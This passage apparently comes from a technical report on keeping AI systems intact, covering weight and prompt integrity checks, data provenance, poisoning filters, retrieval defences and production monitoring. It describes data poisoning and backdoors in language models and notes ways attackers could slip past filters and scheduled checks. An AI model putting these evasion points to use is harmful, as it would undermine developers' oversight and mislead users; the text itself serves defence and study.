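An intruder who controls a server can make its checking program report a match every time. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. A small program built into the hardware uses a public key, also stored there, to check the signature on the server's firmware before running it. The firmware then checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the server stops booting.

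Secure boot doesn't protect a server if an attacker can disable it. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws in widely used firmware for these controllers, which are small computers used to manage servers remotely. After taking over a controller, the company's security researchers could change the host's stored settings and disable secure boot. The firmware's supplier has since issued fixes, but each data centre has to install them.

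Remote attestation lets someone outside a server check what software it has loaded. As the server starts, its hardware hashes each program it loads and signs the list of hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. A second computer compares the list with the expected values. The operator can also keep the model's weights encrypted and give the decryption key only to a server whose list is correct, so a server with altered firmware never gets a usable copy of the model. Nvidia recommends this arrangement for sensitive models.

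Attestation could also show whether Grok is running the system prompt that xAI published. If the hardware's list included a hash of the running prompt, outsiders could compare it with the hash of the published one. xAI would have to design its servers to report this hash, and the list would need a new entry if the prompt changed after startup.

The signed list that attestation produces covers only what the server loaded. It stays the same if someone later alters the weights in memory, so attestation doesn't close the integrity gap that Eclypsium's researchers used.

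### Rechecking weights and prompts during use

Operators could simply check the weights again at intervals, but doing so has been slow. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the time to hash a 100 GB model on a main processor at several minutes. Graphics processors are much faster at it. GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on the main processor in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, and Sentry was up to 269 times faster, which would be about a tenth of a second. (With SHA-256, which modern main processors have special circuits for, the gain was at most about 50 times.)

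Both pairs of researchers use a hash tree to save time. The software splits the weights into blocks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. GPT-2 XL has about a million blocks of 8 kilobytes, so the tree has about 20 levels. When an engineer updates one block, the software recomputes about 20 hashes instead of a million.

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to check models as they load, but an operator could repeat the check every hour. An intruder who knew the schedule could restore the original weights just before each check, so checking at random times would be safer.

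*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recheck models on phones and similar devices. The manufacturer first adjusts the weights so that each layer's output contains a hidden mark. After every 100 tokens of an answer, a protected part of the processor picks a few layers at random, runs them on secret inputs and checks for the mark. If the mark is damaged, the device stops the model. The checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit ones. Running the whole model inside the protected part would have made it roughly six to seven times slower.

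If a model has L layers and an attacker alters t of them, the chance of escaping r rounds that each check k layers is

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 36 layers, four altered and four checked, P is 61% after one round and 0.7% after ten, which is an answer of 1,000 tokens. But the PoisonGPT edit changed only one layer. In that case P is 89% after one round and still 31% after ten. The first check also comes only after 100 tokens, by which time the model could already have named Gagarin as the first man on the Moon.

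The formula assumes that any alteration damages the mark. Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining four layers or the whole model, which alters the model much more than editing one fact would. A small edit might barely affect a layer's output on the secret inputs. As a second safeguard, their system checks for changes to the memory pages that hold the model.

New hardware could in principle check a model's weights continuously. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip design that checks weights every time it reads them from memory. The chip stores the check values in the lowest bits of the weights and holds back results until the checks have passed. In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, reading the weights took 0.41% more time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. Storing the check values in the weights raised perplexity by less than 0.4%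 on average.

The design treats everything outside the chip as untrusted, including memory controllers and devices with direct access to memory, so it should catch the kind of change that Eclypsium's researchers made. However, it can't protect existing servers. It also checks the numbers that the chip stores after reading a prompt, but every check will pass if someone changes the prompt's text before the chip reads it.

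The simplest defence for prompts is to hash the text just before it reaches the model and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. Most system prompts are short enough that this takes almost no time. This check could have blocked the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 if the person responsible couldn't also change the approved hash.

Checking is harder for customers who use a model on somebody else's server, because they see neither the prompt nor the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a record of the model's internal numbers that it can't change later, and the customer audits selected layers without rerunning the model. The overheads were 0.97% and 0.12%, presumably for the provider and the customer respectively. Results varied widely in the tests that involved tampering with the prompt.

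Stojaczyk and Tinoco explain that Stealthium's sensor traces each program that runs on a graphics processor back to the Python code that started it. An engineer could use this to find which module altered the weights. The sensor would presumably miss a change that another device wrote directly into memory, since no program would have run on the processor to make it.

### Arithmetic checksums

A hash can't catch silent data corruption in a calculation, because the stored weights are still correct. A checksum on the arithmetic can. Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and multiply it by (1, 1):

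1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7.

Now add up the columns of the matrix first, which gives (4, 6), and multiply these sums by (1, 1):

4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 10.

The two results, 3 and 7, also add up to 10, as correct results always do. If a faulty chip returns 9 instead of 7, they add up to 12, and the software detects the error.

The check requires little extra arithmetic. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 16.8 million multiplications, and the checksum adds 4,096. But Huang and colleagues note that checksums make the system access memory more often, when memory speed already limits most language models, and that engineers would have to build the checks by hand into many routines. They therefore propose protecting only selected layers.

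Checksums miss some errors. If the chip returned 1 and 9 instead of 3 and 7, the errors would cancel and the total would still be 10. A checksum can also miss a damaged weight. Suppose the 4 in the matrix has become a 6. If the software computes the column sums after the damage, it gets (4, 8) and a total of 12, which matches the sum of the wrong results, 3 and 9. If it stored the column sums before the damage, the expected total is still 10 and the check detects the error.

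Rounding makes small errors harder to catch. In the bf16 format, numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so an error of 1 in a single result could vanish if the software stored the total in that format. Engineers have to allow enough difference between the two totals that ordinary rounding doesn't set off false alarms, but not so much that real errors get through. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) deals with this trade-off in bf16.

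Altenbernd and colleagues point out that checksums work only for linear operations such as matrix multiplication. They also note that when Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines, they mostly failed to find the errors, probably because the errors arose outside the matrix units. This is worrying because most other tests of checksums use simulated errors placed where checksums can detect them.

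*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tests a check that looks for results too large to be possible. The dot product of two rows of numbers can't be larger than their lengths multiplied together. The row (3, 4) has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and (1, 1) has a length of about 1.41, so their dot product can't exceed about 7.07. The correct result is 7, and the check would catch an error that changed it to 9 but miss one that changed it to 6. Even so, in the layers tested, the method detected faults about as well as a modern checksum, with substantially less overhead.

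Software can also check for errors by doing a calculation twice. Xia and colleagues repeat the calculation of queries and keys during training, where errors do the most lasting damage, and compare short fingerprints of the two results. This and lighter checks on other calculations added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. The comparison may still miss errors from a worn-out chip if it produces the same wrong result both times.

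### A safe restart

In a safe restart, the server checks every part that it reloads before it answers any questions.

The operator first prepares a signed list of hashes, which should cover the weights, adapters, settings, vocabulary table, system prompt, search index and serving software. When the server restarts, secure boot brings up a trusted operating system. A checking program then verifies the list's signature, hashes every file again and compares the results with the list. *BadEngram* (2026) includes a program that does this for a model's files and rejects the model if any file is missing, altered or extra. In a test, it accepted the original model and rejected a copy with a backdoor, correctly identifying the six altered groups of weights.

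A valid signature doesn't show that a list is current. A server that finds last year's signed list next to last year's prompt would accept both. To prevent this, each list needs a version number, and the server has to refuse any list older than the latest approved one. xAI said that an update brought back Grok's retired instructions, and a signed list without this rule might not have stopped such an update.

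A server can also load an intact file incorrectly, as SGLang did when it left out a model's final layer on some processors. To catch this, the program has to check the weights again once they are in GPU memory, against a record of a correct load.

If anything fails to match, the server should refuse to answer. Users then get an error message instead of a false statement, so the failure is signalled in Avižienis's sense. Refusing takes the server out of service, so the operator needs other sound servers to take over. Some outages will be unnecessary, for instance when an engineer corrects a typo in the prompt and forgets to sign the new version. If that happens often, somebody will be tempted to switch the check off.

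Training runs need the same protection when they restart from a checkpoint. On OpenSSF's podcast, Maruseac mentioned interns who had sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint, and Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. If the training program had stored a hash somewhere safe when it saved the checkpoint, the restart would have failed instead of spreading the damage. But a hash can't reveal an error that a faulty chip put into the weights before the save.

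The table applies only if no intruder controls the program doing the checking. None of these checks catches training data that was already false when somebody recorded it, a poisoned page on the open web, or a bug in software the operator has approved.

| Check | Data or file changed after recording | Weights changed in memory | Wrong calculation by a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | Yes, but it also rejects harmless edits | No | No |
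| Signature on the weights file alone | Only in the weights | No | No |
| Signature on a list of all files | Yes, in every listed file | No | No |
| Repeating the compression | Yes, if the compressed copy isn't faithful | No | No |
| Secure boot and remote attestation | Yes, in whatever the hardware checks | No | No |
| Rehashing the weights at intervals | Yes, in the weights | Yes, after a delay | No |
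| Random checks of layers | Probably, if the change damages the mark | Probably, after a delay | Rarely |
| Checks at every memory read | Yes, in the weights | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic checksum | Only with column sums from sound weights | Only with column sums from sound weights | Often, in matrix multiplication |
| Repeating a calculation | No | No | Yes, if the error is temporary |
| Safe restart | Yes, including outdated copies | Removes the change without revealing it | No |

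## Data provenance and filtering

Integrity checks don't catch documents that were false from the start. To keep them out, a developer has to know where each document came from or recognise the false ones by their content.

### What a provenance record holds

A provenance record for a web page in a training set would list the page's address, the date the crawler fetched it, its licence, and any later changes software made to the text, such as removing menus or splitting it into pieces. The licence mainly determines whether the developer may use the text. The date matters more for false content, because a vandal's edit may appear in one Wikipedia snapshot and not the next.

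In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, guidance on securing training data. It recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only ledger. Anyone who makes a lasting change to a document adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place, so nobody can alter the history unnoticed.

The simplest use of provenance records is to exclude sources the developer doesn't trust. This works better if the records are detailed. The comments that Graf's team simulated would appear below sound articles, so a developer who knew only each page's address would have to keep both the comment and the article or discard both.

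Records are also useful when a source later turns out to be false. Suppose a developer learns in June that someone took over a medical website in January and changed the doses. A search of the records would find every dataset containing a copy of the site fetched after the takeover, every model trained on those datasets, and every model built on top of those models. It should also find models trained on text that the affected models generated. Clarke's number lists passed on a habit of answering in German even though they contained no German, so a record of AI-generated training text needs to name the model that produced it.

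### Tracing an answer to its documents

A third use of provenance is to trace a suspicious answer back to the documents behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does part of this while the user waits. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The training data for the largest model comes to 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

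Reading all of that for each answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. All the places where "landed on the Moon in" occurs are therefore next to each other, and the software can find them by repeatedly halving the list. A single list of 4.6 trillion entries would need only about

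log₂(4.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42

halvings.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. To filter out common phrases, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, this took 4.46 seconds on average. A language model rated the top document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, so many of the matches were only loosely related to the answer.

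Word-for-word matching would easily find a planted sentence such as "The capital of France is Berlin". It would do worse on the false bushfire story, whose details the models often changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness when matching code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival tool on pieces of 7 tokens but much worse on pieces longer than 15, because each new name broke the match into fragments that many documents share.

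The tool also needs the full training data. Most commercial developers keep theirs secret, so only they could run it on their own models.

### Whether a document caused the answer

A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read it that way. Thousands of documents may contain the same sentence, and the model could have given the same answer without any one of them. A set of documents caused an answer if a model trained without them would have answered differently. Testing this directly requires retraining the model without those documents, which costs too much for large models.

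Researchers use gradients to estimate how much a training document influenced a model's answer. A document gets a high influence score if training on it would change the model's weights in a way that makes the answer more likely.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied this to a model with 8 billion parameters. They checked the scores by training the finished model for one more step on a high-scoring text and measuring how much the probability of the fact rose. Their method was best at finding texts that influenced the model, but keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. Many of the influential texts only mentioned a common name or described the same kind of relation between other things. The two methods' results became more alike as the models grew and trained for longer. An investigator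 probably wants both, since keyword search finds text that might be false and influence scores suggest which text affected the model.

Poisoning usually depends on repetition, which some of these methods handle badly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. TRAK, a well-known method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents.

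Part of the trouble is that a token the model already predicts well has a small gradient. If the model gives the token a probability of p, then

ordinary gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds,

where the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the words that state the fact count for only a hundredth of what they would on the log-odds scale, and the rest of the document drowns them out. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. The share of right documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The facts came from fine-tuning, however, and nobody knows how well the fix would work on a poisoned pretraining set.

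Even a good influence score is only an estimate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which scores corresponded weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. A high score is a reason to read a document closely, but it doesn't prove that deleting the document would correct the answer.

### Duplicates and odd text

Filters look at the content of documents, so they also work on data without provenance records. One basic filter removes duplicates. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by comparing short sequences of words. A post of 100 words contains 96 sequences of five words, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions then share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, or about 90%. A filter set to remove documents that are, for example, more than 80% alike would drop one of them.

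Removing duplicates can greatly weaken crude poisoning. In the earlier example of the obscure chemist, 250 false documents against 20 true ones gave the false birthday a probability of about 93%. If the 250 were near-copies of one post and the 20 were all different, removing duplicates would leave one false document against 20 true ones, and the probability would fall to about 5%. But an attacker can have a language model write 250 different versions.

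Another filter flags statistical outliers, often by perplexity. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi text, flags any sentence whose perplexity is above the 95th percentile for clean sentences, so each language model used for scoring will wrongly flag about 5% of clean sentences. Such a filter would probably catch the documents in Souly's experiments, which contained long runs of random tokens. It would probably miss a fluent falsehood such as "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968", because the sentence is normal English.

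Two tests on fluent poisoned data had poor results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examined poisoned data that someone might offer to developers as a way to raise their models' test scores. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) examined poisoned step-by-step reasoning, using 100 poisoned and 100 clean samples.

| Test | Poisoned material | Poison caught | Clean material wrongly flagged |
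|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | General-knowledge questions | 2.8% | Under 5% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Tweets sorted by sentiment | 0% | Under 5% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Harmless requests that models tend to refuse | 0% | Under 5% |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Step-by-step reasoning | 15% | 18% |

These filters did worse than chance, since removing 5% of all documents at random would catch about 5% of the poison. In the first three tests, the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. For example, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned tweets and 233 for clean ones.

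A reversed filter would discard the most predictable text. On the tweets, it would rank a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time, but on the general-knowledge questions it would do so only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It would also keep gibberish, and an attacker who knew about it could write less smoothly to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech saw the same pattern in their planted Reddit snippets, where a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have kept the planted text and discarded genuine comments.

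### Screening with classifiers and language models

In Graf's simulation, language and quality filters that were not designed to catch poisoned data removed 94.5% of the planted comments that reached them, but enough got through for an attack.

A classifier trained to detect such planted snippets might do better, but Zhang and colleagues point out that no labelled collection exists to train it on, and that it would always lag behind the attackers' latest methods. It would also discard genuine advice that happens to mention a product.

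Developers can instead ask a language model to judge each text. For the three research agents the Cornell team tested, judging only the snippets from sites where users write the content would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, which seems manageable. It is less clear whether this works, since the language models used as judges in *Thought-Transfer* could not reliably separate poisoned reasoning from clean reasoning. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found that harmful training data can pass screening.

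Comparing text with known facts looks more promising for catching plain falsehoods. Alber's team checked a model's answers this way, and a developer could in principle do the same with training documents.

### What a low false-alarm rate costs

Poisoned documents are so rare that even an excellent filter mostly flags sound ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of sound ones, which is far better than anything in the table. In a dataset of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would catch

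0.90 × 250 = 225

poisoned documents and discard

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

sound ones. Only about one flagged document in 4,400 would be poisoned.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged documents. A developer who deletes them all loses 0.1% of the data, which hardly matters for most subjects. The 25 poisoned documents left would also be fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly's experiments. But if staff spent a minute checking each flagged document before deleting it, it would take them about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person.

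The losses would probably also be uneven. Filters for odd text tend to flag unusual subjects, dialects and small languages, where a dataset may have only a few true documents to counteract a false one. An attacker who expects the filter can also plant 2,500 documents so that 250 survive.

### Limiting what one retrieved passage can do

A system that retrieves documents has to filter them while the user waits, but it handles only a few at a time. If it filters five passages per question, a 5% false-alarm rate means it wrongly discards about one sound passage every four questions.

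*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes splitting each retrieved passage in two and measuring the perplexity of each part. If the difference is unusually large compared with texts known to be sound, the system treats the passage as poisoned. It also checks the higher value, presumably to catch passages that are odd throughout. Passages made by pasting a question in front of a falsehood may well show a large difference between the parts, but a fluent post like the Cornell team's restaurant recommendation probably would not.

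Other defences limit the influence of each passage without trying to recognise poison. In 2024, Xiang and colleagues proposed one called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage, or small group of passages, separately and the software then combines the answers. A simple majority vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Say that a passages lead to the correct answer and b passages to the most common wrong one. At worst, each planted passage pushes out one correct vote and adds a wrong one, which cuts the lead by two. So n planted passages can't change the result as long as

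a − b > 2n.

If eight of ten passages support the right answer and one supports a wrong answer, the right answer leads by seven. Three planted passages cannot change that result, whatever they contain. RobustRAG combines answers in more elaborate ways because correct answers may be worded differently, but it offers the same kind of guarantee for some questions.

The guarantee is weakest on obscure subjects. If only two passages answer the question and one of them is planted, the vote can tie. If the attacker fills the whole list of retrieved passages, as in the main PoisonedRAG tests, no correct votes remain.

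Reading passages separately also lowers accuracy on questions that need facts from two of them. For example, to say which country a film's director was born in, the model may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Answering ten times instead of once also takes more computing.

A system can also weight votes by how reliable the source is. If a page from NASA counted for ten and a Reddit post for one, an attacker would need more than ten posts to outvote NASA on the date of the landing. But anything that appears on a reputable site would get that site's weight, including the scammers' phone numbers on university websites. Weights also don't help when the only source is a poor one, as with Germain's hot-dog ranking. The system could decline to answer unless the total weight reached some minimum, but it would then leave many ordinary questions unanswered,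 such as those about restaurants in Austin, where the best advice may well be on Reddit.

### Removing poison after discovery

Once an operator finds poisoned text, they can delete it from a private database and rebuild the index, or block the page if it is on the open web. Removing the text's effect from a model's weights is much harder.

The surest way to remove the effects of poisoned documents is to retrain the model without them, provided that the developer has found them all. If the documents are scattered at random through the training data, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the first one was used saves little computation. With n poisoned documents, the first comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through training. For 250 documents that is 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run. The saving is large only if the poison arrived late, for instance in a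 fine-tuning dataset from a contractor, and the developer can confirm this from its records.

Developers use unlearning to try to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain documents. One common method runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training on good text to limit the damage. This takes far less computation than training again, but the developer still has to know which documents to unlearn, and the model may also lose related true facts.

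Machine unlearning also doesn't seem to work very well against poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they did not remove the poison's effects, even with a fairly generous amount of computing. A developer should also test a repaired model with indirect questions, because some of Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models answered only direct questions correctly.

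Li and colleagues survey other defences for finished models. These defences look for signs of a backdoor, catch inputs that contain a trigger, or restore the model's normal behaviour. They generally need access to the weights and a small set of trustworthy data, so a customer who can only send questions to someone else's model can't use them.

### Official guidance and law

The agencies' nonbinding guidance of May 2025 suggests saving Wikipedia articles in a random order, or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them, so that a vandal can't time a false edit to fall just before the snapshot. It also suggests trusting an item from a general web crawl only when many websites agree on it. This would make an attack harder, but it would also exclude true facts that only one site records. Copies of a false post on many sites would count as agreement unless the developer removed duplicates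 first.

NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data during training, so that it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. This is sound advice for correcting a false fact, such as a wrong birthday, if the new data includes the right one, but it is doubtful for backdoors. Souly's 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor at every dataset size tested, and Clarke's clean lists made a backdoor stronger.

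Another suggestion is to train several models and take the majority answer. If ten models were each trained on a different tenth of the data, 250 poisoned documents would come to about 25 per model. But each model would learn from much less text, and the operator would have to run all ten.

The guidance prescribes no exact method for filtering web-scale data and calls it "a best-effort endeavor", which seems fair given the detection rates above. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

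The European Union's AI Act includes a legal duty to guard against data poisoning, but that duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be resilient against attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The article sets no detection rate and does not mention poisoned web pages that a system reads when answering, although its wording on inputs designed to cause mistakes could arguably cover them.

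*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

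An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about the Moon landing is not a high-risk system in this sense. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points to a separate provision for general-purpose models, Article 55, which requires cybersecurity protection for the most capable of them but doesn't mention data poisoning by name.

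## Monitoring, diagnosis and recovery

Filters and integrity checks let some corruption through, so operators also have to watch what a system does once people are using it.

### How operators watch a live system

Before a change goes live, engineers usually test it with fixed questions that have known answers, such as the year of the Moon landing. They then release it to a small trial group of users, called a canary group, before everyone else. Anthropic did both in 2025, along with safety evaluations and spot checks. Operators can also keep sending test questions to the servers that the public uses, a practice called evaluation in production.

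Real conversations far outnumber test questions, but nobody has checked the answers for accuracy. Software can still flag output that an intact model almost never produces. A handful of English answers containing Thai characters is enough to show that something is wrong. Counting how often phrases appear would probably have caught Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025. Ordinary false statements are harder to catch because the software needs a reference to check them against, such as the medical knowledge graph that Alber's team used.

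Many existing alarms don't measure whether generated content is true. One Microsoft monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but a call that returns a fluent, false answer counts as a success. Microsoft's monitors for generative AI were also less varied than those for its other cloud services, and a larger share of the incidents they reported were false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%). Chen and colleagues think this is partly because the services were young, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Their data ends in February 2024, so the monitors have probably improved since then.

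User reports reveal some problems that the monitors miss. A user's question goes through the whole system, including that user's memory notes and whichever server handles the request, and no set of test questions covers all those combinations.

### How many tests it takes to notice a fault

Take a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first. If an engineer sends n test questions and each goes to a random server, the chance that at least one meets the fault is

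1 − (1 − 0.008)^n.

This reaches 95% at n = 373. Where routing is "sticky", each question has to start a new conversation.

Meeting the fault is much easier than noticing it. Suppose that the system normally gets 10% of the test questions wrong and that affected requests get 50% wrong. (Anthropic published neither figure, so these are only for illustration.) About three of the 373 answers would come from faulty servers. One or two of those would be wrong, among about 37 ordinary mistakes. The overall error rate would rise only from 10% to

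0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 50% = 10.32%.

To be reasonably sure that such a small rise isn't chance, the engineer needs a great many answers. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after. With 0.10 and 0.1032, n is about 140,000 answers before the change and another 140,000 after it. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the error rate would be 16.4% and about 435 answers before and after would do.

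Engineers need far fewer answers if they know which type of server gave each one, because they can then compare 10% with 50% directly. That takes only about 20 answers from each type. But someone has to think of dividing the answers by server type rather than by country, time of day or question length.

Easy questions also make corruption easier to detect. If the intact system missed only 0.1% of the questions and half the answers to affected requests were still wrong, about 2,900 answers before and after would be enough to detect the fault. A question about the Moon landing is therefore a better test of corruption than a hard benchmark question, at least for a fault like the one that dropped the most probable token. Questions with two nearly tied answers are better for finding small hardware errors.

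An engineer who ran a test at the 5% significance level every hour would get about one false alarm a day. Avoiding that requires a stricter threshold, which means testing even more answers.

More testing doesn't help find a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger. None of the test questions contains it, so the backdoor doesn't affect the measured error rate, however many questions are run. Guessing the trigger is hopeless too, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

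### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed its bugs

Users started to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September. For most of that time the error affected only 0.8% of requests, too few to show up in an ordinary benchmark.

The small share of affected requests doesn't fully explain why the fault went undetected in the last days of August, when up to 16% of requests were misrouted. On the assumptions above, a few hundred test questions on the live system would then have been enough to detect it. But if only 15% of the answers to misrouted requests were wrong, the engineers would have needed about 23,000 questions before and after. Anthropic says its evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting, partly because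 Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the effect on test scores may well have been small.

Anthropic gives other reasons why the bugs were hard to diagnose. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the faulty ones. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which together looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

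The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. This should catch faults that exist only in production, such as routing errors, but single-question tests could not have triggered the 2026 bug that cleared Claude's reasoning, because that bug required an idle session.

### Tests that outsiders can run

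A customer who uses a model on someone else's servers can't inspect the software, but can test whether the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the hosted model with answers from a reference, which can be a copy of the model that the tester runs or the same service at an earlier date. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then calculate

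D = (average match within the first set) + (average match within the second set) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

D is close to zero if both sets come from the same model. Suppose the answer is a single token. The reference gives "1969" 90% of the time and "1968" 10%, while the hosted model gives each 50% of the time. The average match is 0.82 within the first set, 0.50 within the second and 0.50 between them, so D is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

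With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. In summer 2024, Gao's team tried it on 31 services that hosted Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't mean the answers are false, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money.

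Some services also return the log-probabilities of the tokens they generate, which reveal much more about the model than the text does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of further training. They estimated that hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so nobody outside those companies knows whether any of the changes were faults.

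*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts where the model's top two tokens are tied. The software divides token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. If a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01, its probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap becomes 10 and the probability rises to 99.995%. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. One matched an entry in the provider's public changelog, where the provider reported redirecting requests to an entirely different model.

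These methods work well when a change affects every answer, but testing at the border between two tokens can't detect a change on a server that the test doesn't reach. The monitoring of the 53 services used 15 answers a day. At that rate, the daily chance of encountering Anthropic's routing error would have been about 11% at first, and one odd answer would have looked like noise.

Two papers from 2026 deal with changes that affect only some requests. Their methods were designed to catch providers who secretly send part of their traffic to a cheaper model, but much the same statistics apply to a fault in part of a system. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers and strings, because each model's supposedly random output has its own patterns. For pairs of models that were different enough to test, the method detected a switch of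 30% of requests to the other model 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. It also flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, apparently because they had compressed it differently or ran it on different software.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. The test adjusts for legitimate differences in configuration, such as temperature, and counts the answers that remain unusually surprising. When another model handled 10% of traffic, adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao's, detected nothing with 200 requests. The new test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings and falsely flagged services that had made no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. When only 5% of traffic was substituted, its detection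 rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the models and settings. At Anthropic's 0.8%, a batch of 200 requests would contain only one or two affected answers on average.

This test requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or ChatGPT. The companies themselves could.

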